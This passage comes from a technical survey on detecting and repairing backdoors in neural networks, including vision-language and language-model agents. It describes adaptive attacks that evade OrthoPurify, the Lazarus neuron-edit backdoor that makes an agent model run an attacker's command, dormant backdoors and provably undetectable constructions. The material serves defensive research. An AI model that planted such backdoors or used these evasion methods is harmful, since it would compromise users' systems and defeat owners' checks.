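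Every older defence tested left at least 93% of this energy in place, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. OrthoPurify's low figure is expected, because the method works by deleting this part of the update. The high figure for the older defences is more informative, because one of them, Fine-Pruning, had still reduced the ASR of one LLaVA backdoor to 0.59%. A backdoor can therefore almost stop working while the weights that carried it stay nearly intact.

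### How an average hides what the model forgot

Average clean accuracy has a similar blind spot. Song and colleagues compare each class's accuracy before and after a repair. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the preservation loss is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

The reported measures are the largest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst 20% of classes. A class that improves counts as zero loss, so it cannot offset one that gets worse.

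Take ten test images, two from each of five classes.

| Class | First image | Second image | Class accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right → wrong | right → wrong | 100% → 0% | 100 |
| Dog | right → right | right → right | 100% → 100% | 0 |
| Horse | right → right | wrong → right | 50% → 100% | 0 |
| Ship | right → right | wrong → right | 50% → 100% | 0 |
| Truck | right → wrong | wrong → right | 50% → 50% | 0 |

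The model gets seven images right both before and after the repair, so its average accuracy stays at 70%. But it can no longer recognise cats, which shows up as a worst-class loss of 100 points. A class-by-class measure still misses the change in the truck row, where the model now fails on a truck it used to recognise but gets a different one right. Comparing the answers image by image shows that the repair broke three of the seven that had been right.

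Even without such compensation, averaging over many classes hides a failure in one of them. If one class out of 100 loses 52 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only 0.52 points.

The 52-point figure comes from an experiment by Song and colleagues, who tested six repairs against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. They chose the strength of each repair in the usual way before examining the classes separately. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The last row averages only two runs because the other never reached an ASR of 10% or less. I-BAU and D3 both retrain the suspect model, and the Input-Aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

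| Dataset and attack | Repair | Change in average accuracy | Worst class's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | ANP | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | +0.69 | 25.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Fine-tuning | +0.93 | 0.75 |

In both ANP rows, the attacker's target class was the worst affected in every run. This makes sense because ANP prunes neurons that push images towards that class, and some of them presumably also help to recognise its real members. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected, so it is not a reliable place to look for damage. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes, even on the same backdoored model.

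Some of the smaller worst-class losses may be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes the outcome for ten images in each class, with losses and gains equally likely. The average effect is zero, but each class's score varies with a standard deviation of about three points, and the worst of 100 classes would typically lose about eight. Fine-tuning against WaNet on CIFAR-100 gave a worst-class loss of 9 points, which is about what chance would produce in this example. Averaging three runs doesn't remove the effect, because the worst class is picked within each run first. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large to explain this way.

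All of this concerns image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. A chat model has no such list, but its benchmark averages can hide losses in the same way. A defender could break the scores down by subject, language or type of request. If the model has one main task, the defender could also compare its individual answers before and after the repair.

### The main methods side by side

| Method | The defender must hold | What the repair edits | Training | Side effects measured |
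|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR | Triggered images, or clean ones and a reconstructed trigger | All trained weights, along one vector | A copy, then discarded | Average accuracy |
| OrthoPurify | Pretrained weights, 64 clean examples | A few directions of each matrix's update | Eight steps on the pretrained weights | Caption and question scores, also on clean models |
| ProtoPurify | Pretrained weights, a collection of known backdoors | Pieces of the updates in later layers | Many copies, in advance | Task accuracy, also on clean models |
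| NEEDLE | The trigger, ordinary and harmful prompts | Output matrices of layers 12–34 | None | Benchmarks, harmful answers, word probabilities, accidental triggering |
| BD-VAX | Clean examples, a guess at the behaviour | 3% to 8% of feed-forward neurons | Twelve copies, then the repaired model | General ability |
| DeCNIP | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary questions | About 0.1% of neurons | None | Programming, conversation, everyday instructions |
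| Fine-Pruning | Clean validation data | The least active neurons, then all weights | The repaired model | Average and class accuracy |
| ANP | 500 clean images | Neurons sensitive to small changes | A mask only | Average and class accuracy |
| CLP | Only the model | Channels with large norms | None | Average accuracy |
| RNP | 500 clean images | Filters that the mask turns off | A discarded copy, then a mask | Average and class accuracy |

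A short entry in the last column means that fewer people have looked for damage, so it isn't evidence that the method does little harm. Song and colleagues reported the class accuracies for Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP years after other researchers had published the methods. Kim and colleagues measured harmful answers separately, which is how they found that removing a direction can make a model less safe.

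### Repair, replace or discard?

Replacing a suspect model means going back to a trusted version and repeating the fine-tuning with data the owner controls. This is usually the better choice for an owner who has the data and can repeat the training, because it avoids the question of what a repair left behind. Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has learned something the owner can't easily teach again. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the suspect models had trained on 3,000 examples, while the defender had 64, which were enough to guide an edit but would hardly have been enough to train a replacement.

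A defender who knows the trigger is in a much better position, because they can try several repairs and measure how well each one works. They can also train the model on triggered inputs with correct answers, which is the repair with the best evidence of lasting in image classifiers. The language-model version, OSFT, is less dependable, since it left most of the key-leak backdoor in place.

Another option is to leave the weights alone and treat every input at run time. Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify with two such defences, PurMM and CleanSight. All three stopped BadNet completely, but against TrojVLM the run-time methods left an ASR of 50% and 11.7%. The one-time repair also had less total overhead after 16 queries in one case and 68 in the other.

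A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test the repair method by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the suspect model. They then repair the copy and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the model's answers to triggered inputs, and its accuracy on each class. If the repair fails, the defender has good reason not to rely on the method. Success shows that the method and its settings can work on this model, though the unknown backdoor may be of a different kind.

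The decision then depends on how much harm one triggered failure would do. A photo-sorting model that might occasionally mislabel a picture is worth repairing even if nobody can confirm that the repair worked. But a defender should discard a model that writes code for a company's servers if it came from an unknown source and there is no trusted base model to compare it with, because the defender then has no trigger to test and no reference for OrthoPurify or ProtoPurify.

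## Do the repairs hold when an attacker manipulates the weights?

Most of the backdoors described so far came from attackers who poisoned the training data and did not try to make the backdoor survive a repair. Every repair relies on some sign that ordinary poisoning leaves in the model, such as a direction that clean training would not have used or a neuron that clean inputs never activate. An attacker who controls the weights can try to avoid leaving that sign, and if they succeed, the repair edits the wrong weights or none at all. In 2018, Liu and colleagues evaded their own pruning rule this way by making a backdoor share its neurons with clean behaviour.

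### Training a backdoor to look harmless

OrthoPurify assumes that the backdoor needs some direction at a wide angle to everything in a harmless update. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, tested it against an attacker who knows this and trains with a penalty of strength λ on changes outside the leading directions of a harmless update. They tested LLaVA on image captioning with the BadNet trigger. The table gives the ASR in percent without a defence and after OrthoPurify at three angle thresholds, then the caption score on clean images.

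| λ | No defence | 50° (default) | 30° | 20° | CIDEr, no defence | CIDEr, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 112.7 | 112.2 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 122.4 | 116.2 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 15.6 | 0 | 117.9 | 123.3 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 122.0 | 120.3 |
| 0.26 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 21.1 | 0 | 125.4 | 116.9 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 | 123.3 | 117.1 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 122.8 | 116.2 |
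| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 118.4 | 116.0 |

The attack succeeded at the default threshold. For every λ from 0.1 to 0.27, the backdoor still worked more than 91% of the time after the repair, and the clean score did not reveal it. At λ = 0.1, the clean score was 122.4 before the repair and 122.9 after it, so a defender without the trigger would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR to 0% at every λ. When a direction is at an angle $\phi$ to the harmless subspace, a share $\sin^2\phi$ of its squared length lies outside that subspace. This share is 59% at 50° and 12% at 20°, so the lower threshold leaves the attacker a much smaller share to use.

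A threshold of 20° will also mark some directions that belong to the task, whereas the default of 50° fell between the angles of the task's directions and those of the backdoor's. The caption score fell moderately in this test, by 3.4 points on average and 8.5 at worst over the five settings where the constrained backdoor worked. But these results come from one trigger, one model and one task, and OrthoPurify had already reduced LLaVA's performance on question answering more than on captioning when there was no backdoor to remove.

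The backdoor collapsed beyond λ = 0.27, even before the defender intervened. Yang and colleagues infer that the attacker faces an unavoidable trade-off, because a backdoor needs directions that deviate from normal learning and the penalty suppresses those directions. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. The ASR dropped from 93.8% to 5.5% between two neighbouring values of λ, which may reflect how training behaves under this penalty as much as what a backdoor requires. The defender also changed the threshold after seeing the attack, and the attacker did not get to respond.

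The 0% figures are also less precise than those in the main experiments. Every ASR in the table is a multiple of 1/128, allowing for rounding, so the test probably used 128 images. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

### Spreading the update out

OrthoPurify also assumes that the backdoor lies within the ten largest pieces of each update. In a second test with the same model and trigger, the attacker penalised the size of the largest pieces to try to push the backdoor into smaller ones that the method never examines.

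| Penalty | Largest singular value | ASR before | ASR after | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Directions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.94 | 100 | 0 | 123.14 | 126.08 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 3.68 | 100 | 0 | 127.27 | 127.39 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 100 | 7.6 | 129.53 | 123.62 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 99.4 | 0 | 123.57 | 116.87 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 99.8 | 0 | 129.87 | 120.52 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 1.46 | 99.8 | 0 | 131.34 | 118.52 | 17 |

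The attack mostly failed, although in one setting a backdoor survived at 7.6%. The penalty shrank the largest piece by up to 63%, but it shrank the pieces used for the task along with those used for the backdoor, so their order hardly changed.

The last two columns show that the attacker's penalty made the repair more damaging to the captions, an effect that Yang and colleagues do not discuss. Without the penalty, the repair slightly improved the captions. At the strongest penalty, it lowered their score by 12.8 points because it marked 17 directions instead of 7. The counts exceed ten, so they presumably cover both of the adapter's matrices, which have 20 leading directions between them. A repair that deletes 17 of 20 directions is no longer specific to the backdoor. It still removed the backdoor, but a defender who follows the advice to lower $k$ when the clean score drops would examine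 fewer directions and might miss it.

Yang and colleagues also tried two unusual attacks that were not aimed at the defence. In one, the attacker trained a noisy copy of the adapter and added the resulting update to the real one. In the other, the attacker trained the model to give one of three different outputs at random. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from about 100% to 0% in both cases. The first result shows that OrthoPurify can work even when the update was not trained on the exact weights it is added to.

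Most repairs have had less testing than this, but the people who designed these attacks also wanted the defence to succeed. A more patient outsider might find a better attack.

### Editing a few neurons by hand

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model. In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin introduced handcrafted backdoors, which directly change the parameters of a trained image classifier. These backdoors involve no poisoned data, so inspecting the training set won't reveal them. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that the stealth of such attacks has usually rested on heuristics or on tests against particular defences.

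Later attacks edited the weights of language models directly, and some repairs have worked against them. DeCNIP weakened BadEdit and JailbreakEdit about as much as it weakened backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and ProtoPurify's tests included BadEdit.

In November 2026, a Microsoft team published an attack called Lazarus (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). (This Zeng is not the one who compared dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.) The team changed fewer than ten neurons in a language model's last feed-forward layer, choosing dormant ones, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. When the trigger appears, the edited neurons make the model write a short command. If the model runs as an agent, meaning that software carries out the commands it writes, that command can download and start a much longer program. So although editing only a few neurons keeps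 the attacker's text short, it doesn't limit the harm that text can do.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for working at a command line, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer made the model produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the untriggered ones. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, one version of the attack reached 83.7%. The researchers measured these rates mainly on recorded sessions, by checking whether the model would predict the command at the right place, so the rates could differ when the model runs freely.

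Ordinary benchmarks did not expose the edits. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. On competition mathematics from 2025, the clean model answered 61.7% of problems correctly, and the edited versions answered 57.5% and 60.4%. An owner who noticed these differences would probably attribute them to chance. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

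### Why the original weights expose such an edit

Microsoft's main advice is to compare every model with its stated base model. This kind of edit makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas legitimate fine-tuning and rounding slightly change nearly all the weights.

The comparison has to be neuron by neuron. Suppose honest fine-tuning moves the weights of each of 12,000 neurons by a distance of 0.1, and an attacker also moves seven neurons by 3. The squared distances add up to 120 for the honest changes and 63 for the attacker's, so the overall lengths are about 11 and 8. The total size of the update would not look odd. But each of the seven neurons has moved thirty times as far as the others, so sorting the neurons by how far they moved puts those seven at the top.

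If the publisher claims the copy is unmodified, the check is even simpler, because any difference from the original is a reason to reject it.

Without the original weights, a defender cannot sort neurons by how much their weights changed. Nor can he run OrthoPurify or ProtoPurify, which both start from the weight update. He also cannot restore the old values, which is the best repair for a hand edit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

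The comparison also fails if the base is compromised. Zeng and colleagues worry that an employee could edit the weights before the company releases them, so that the official version contains the backdoor. They recommend signed records of where a model came from and how it changed. A signature shows who vouched for a file and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but not whether the file was safe when it was signed.

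### Looking for the edit without a reference

Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect their edits from the model alone. They built 114 edited versions of three models and collected 103 unedited public models. An AI agent helped find features that distinguish the edited models from the unedited ones, and the researchers added others based on how the attack works.

Two features measure size. One adds up the logarithms of the lengths of a neuron's three weight vectors,

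$$s_n = \log\lVert w^{\text{gate}}_n\rVert + \log\lVert w^{\text{in}}_n\rVert + \log\lVert w^{\text{out}}_n\rVert,$$

and looks for a neuron whose total is unusually high or low for its layer. The other uses each neuron's rank instead of its length. The remaining three concern the neuron with the largest outgoing vector: how large that vector is, how closely it points towards a single vocabulary item, and how similar the neuron's two incoming vectors are. A simple classifier, trained on 151 of the models and tested on the other 66, turned these features into a verdict.

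| Features used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the outgoing vector | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Alignment with one vocabulary item | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| All three based on the attack | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Both size features | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

These rates may not carry over to a real model hub. The full detector wrongly flagged three of the only 31 clean models in the test, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The edited models in the training and test sets were also variants of the same three base models, which makes the test easier than detecting edits to a new base model. The detector's features also come only from the last feed-forward layer, where this attack makes its changes.

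Even if the rates held, most flags would be false alarms when tampering is rare. If ten of 10,000 uploaded models were edited, the detector would flag about nine of those ten and about 970 of the others. A flag could justify inspecting a model more closely, but it would hardly justify rejecting it.

The researchers also asked two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each checkpoint. Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one clean checkpoint. It gave no verdict on the rest, so it never called any model clean. Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited checkpoints but called 41% of them clean, so its clean verdicts are weak evidence that a model is clean.

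In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, though the research paper does give test rates. His stronger objection is that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues largely concede this by listing tests on other kinds of edit as future work.

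### Would a repair remove it?

No one appears to have published a test of a projection or neuron repair on Lazarus edits. Zeng and colleagues observe that the edited neurons are candidates for Fine-Pruning because they have little effect on ordinary predictions, but add that this does not establish whether any particular pruning rule removes the backdoor. The table lists what one might expect of each repair, based on how it works.

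| Repair | What it looks for | What it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs | Quiet neurons, among many harmless ones that are just as quiet |
| CLP | Neurons with unusually large weights | Large weights in some edited models but not all |
| ANP | Neurons that small changes can set off | Neurons that stay firmly off without the trigger |
| OrthoPurify | Directions missing from a harmless update | A change to a few neurons, which fits within ten directions |
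| DeCNIP | Strings that unlock harmful answers | A command that has nothing to do with refusal |
| NEEDLE | One direction per layer, given the trigger | Several neurons that each write something different |

Fine-Pruning is the obvious defense to try, but the order in which it prunes neurons matters. In image classifiers, it had to remove most of the layer's neurons before the backdoor stopped working. A language model may not tolerate losing that many, and stopping early could leave the attacker's edited neurons intact.

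ANP's small changes would probably not activate these neurons. Most current language models have no bias terms in these layers, so slightly rescaling a neuron's incoming weights leaves a negative sum negative. Such rescaling cannot open a closed gate, although changes to earlier layers might.

OrthoPurify compares the top ten singular components of the update to each weight matrix. If an attacker changes only seven neurons, each update has at most seven components, so the comparison covers all of them. In that case, though, the defender has the original weights and can restore them. The method would be useful when the edit is part of a large, valuable fine-tuning update, but the edit might then fall outside the top ten. The clean reference might also lack some of what the model learned from legitimate fine-tuning.

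A defender might need to remove only one edited neuron, because a command usually fails if one piece of it is missing. But a language model that has written half of a familiar command may well complete the rest without that neuron. Anyone with the edited models could easily check this.

Microsoft's advice to companies does not rely on repair. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's other recommendations include running an agent's code in an isolated environment, restricting the agent's network access and requiring human approval before it runs consequential commands. These measures limit the damage from a backdoor that every scan and repair has missed.

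### Backdoors that wait for the model to change

All the repairs assume that the backdoor is active when the defender examines the model, but some backdoors are not yet active at that point. The backdoor in *BadBone* (2026) stays dormant until someone adapts the model to a new task, and others become active only after pruning. Attacks that take effect only after fine-tuning used to require the user's data or something close to it, but at least one recent version does not.

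Testing a dormant backdoor can mislead even a defender who has the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is near zero both before and after the repair, so the repair appears to have worked whether or not it removed the backdoor. Methods that compare activations with and without the trigger have the same problem, because the trigger may not yet change the activations.

A defender could instead wait and repair the adapted model, but OrthoPurify may then fail to remove the backdoor. If clean fine-tuning activates the backdoor, the harmless reference update also contains the activating change. Both updates then share the direction of that change, so the angle between them is small and OrthoPurify keeps it. The comparison works only if the original weights contain no dormant backdoor, and in this attack they do contain one.

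Pruning-activated backdoors break a more basic assumption, that removing a neuron can only weaken the attack. A network's output is a sum of contributions, and some neurons suppress a behaviour, so removing one of them releases it. The features described earlier that switch off when a backdoor fires are an example. An attacker who can predict which neurons people will prune can plant a backdoor that activates when those neurons are removed. Fine-Pruning and CLP choose neurons by published rules, and many owners also prune models to make them smaller and faster.

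Whether a repair would trigger such a trap depends on how closely the neurons it selects match those the attacker expected it to select. DeCNIP's damping may not avoid the trap, because reducing a restraining neuron to a tenth of its strength removes most of the restraint.

The owner should test the weights that will actually run. A model that passed its tests before fine-tuning, rounding, pruning or repair has to pass them again afterwards. The owner should also keep a copy from before the repair, so that an edit that makes the model worse can be undone.

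### What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

So far each attack has evaded some methods but not others, so a better detector may still be possible. Some theoretical results are meant to rule this out under certain assumptions. They concern efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One construction borrows from digital signatures, where only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, an observer who can query the model but not read its weights has no efficient way to find an input that reveals the backdoor. This guarantee does not cover a defender who can read the weights. The second construction covers this defender too, but only for simple networks with one layer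 of random weights, and its proof assumes that certain statistical problems are hard.

The random weights matter to the proof because claiming that a backdoored model looks clean requires a description of clean models. In these networks, the clean weights come from a known distribution. No such distribution is known for the weights of an ordinary trained model.

Choudhary and colleagues get around this for pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They treat the classifier with random noise added to its weights as the clean model. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a faint hidden signal in its fully connected layers, the final layers that turn image features into class scores. They prove that telling the two models apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a known problem.

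In that problem, someone hands over $t$ vectors with $d$ entries each and asks which of two sources they came from:

$$y_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\ I_d) \qquad\text{or}\qquad y_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\ I_d + \beta\,vv^\top).$$

The first source is pure noise. Vectors from the second vary slightly more along one hidden direction $v$, by an amount $\beta$, and only $k$ entries of $v$ are nonzero. If $d$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 100, there are more than $10^{240}$ ways to choose those entries, so trying them all is infeasible. A large enough $\beta$ can be detected without trying every choice, but researchers widely believe that no efficient method works when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\beta$ is small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$. In the backdoor, each altered column of a weight matrix corresponds to one vector.

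The proof also needs a margin condition: the top class's score must lead the others by enough that the noise can't change any image's label. The noisy reference model then gives the same labels as the original and can fairly count as clean. Suppose the noise can shift each class's score by at most 1. An image that scores 9 for "cat" and 6 for "dog" is still labeled a cat, since the lead remains at least 1, but the label might change for an image that scores 6.5 and 6.

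In experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors flagged backdoored models an average of 12 percentage points more often than clean ones. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate in some cases, but not reliably.

Those experiments also show some gap between the theorem and real networks. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points compared with the clean baseline. A reference model that computes the same function as the original would lose no accuracy, so anyone who knew what the accuracy should be could detect an 8.5-point loss with an ordinary test set. The theorem guarantees only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as networks grow, not that it is tiny at any particular size.

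### What the theorem means for a repair

The theorem limits repairs that work from the weights alone. A method that could reliably find the hidden direction could also serve as a detector, by checking whether the weights vary more along it. If detection is infeasible, so is finding the direction, which a projection needs. In this setting, OrthoPurify's leading pieces would be mostly noise.

The proof is less relevant to a defender with more information. Someone who has the trigger can compare activations with and without it, as NEEDLE does, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Someone who has the original file can see that the suspect file differs from it, but can't tell whether the difference is noise alone or noise with a backdoor in it. Choudhary and colleagues would call a detector unsound if it rejected both kinds of file. But a cautious company doesn't need to accept a model with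 unexplained noise, so it can reject the suspect file and install the original.

The result also covers only the fully connected layers of image classifiers, and the attack does not change the rest of the network. A defender with enough clean images could replace those layers with newly trained ones, which would remove the planted signal without anyone having to find it. This is retraining rather than an edit, and the trigger might keep some of its effect because the attacker tuned it to the part of the network that remains.

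The closest result for language models is by Kalavasis and colleagues. Choudhary and colleagues describe it as a construction that can hide a backdoor in any neural network, including a language model, but depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. Lazarus already works on real language models, but it leaves large changes in a few neurons that a defender could find. No published attack yet seems to work on real language models and also come with a proof that it is undetectable.

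### Can one remove a backdoor without detecting it?

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should turn to defences that neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible, even for undetectable backdoors. They place conditions on the task rather than the model. The correct answers must follow a rule structured enough that the answer at one input can be worked out from the answers at other, random-looking inputs.

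For example, suppose the correct answer is given by the linear function $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, and the model is right on most inputs but wrong on those with the trigger. The defender wants the answer at $(3, 1)$ but suspects that this input contains the trigger. To avoid giving the model this input, the defender picks a random vector, say $(5, -2)$, and queries the model at $(3,1) + (5,-2) = (8,-1)$ and at $(5,-2)$. The model returns 15 and 8, and the difference is 7, which is the correct value of $f(3,1)$.

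If the model is wrong on 1% of such random inputs, a pair of queries contains an error at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure three times with new random vectors and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.1%. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a cleverer trigger, because the defender chooses the random vectors afterwards.

The 2024 paper proves results of this kind for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Its method for these tasks protects each input of interest separately, leaving the backdoor in place without ever triggering it. A second method cleans up the whole model at once when the correct answers are close to a function mostly determined by a few large Fourier coefficients, which is roughly a sum of a few simple repeating patterns. Both methods only query the model, so they neither need its weights nor edit them.

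Photographs and text are not known to meet any such condition. Adding a random image to a picture of a cat gives a picture with no useful relation to the label "cat", and there is no obvious way to add two sentences. The nearest practical equivalent is to treat every model as suspect, as Yang and colleagues recommend with OrthoPurify, and to accept some loss on the clean ones. That approach comes with no proof, and its central step, finding the direction to remove, should fail on the hidden signal in the image classifiers above.
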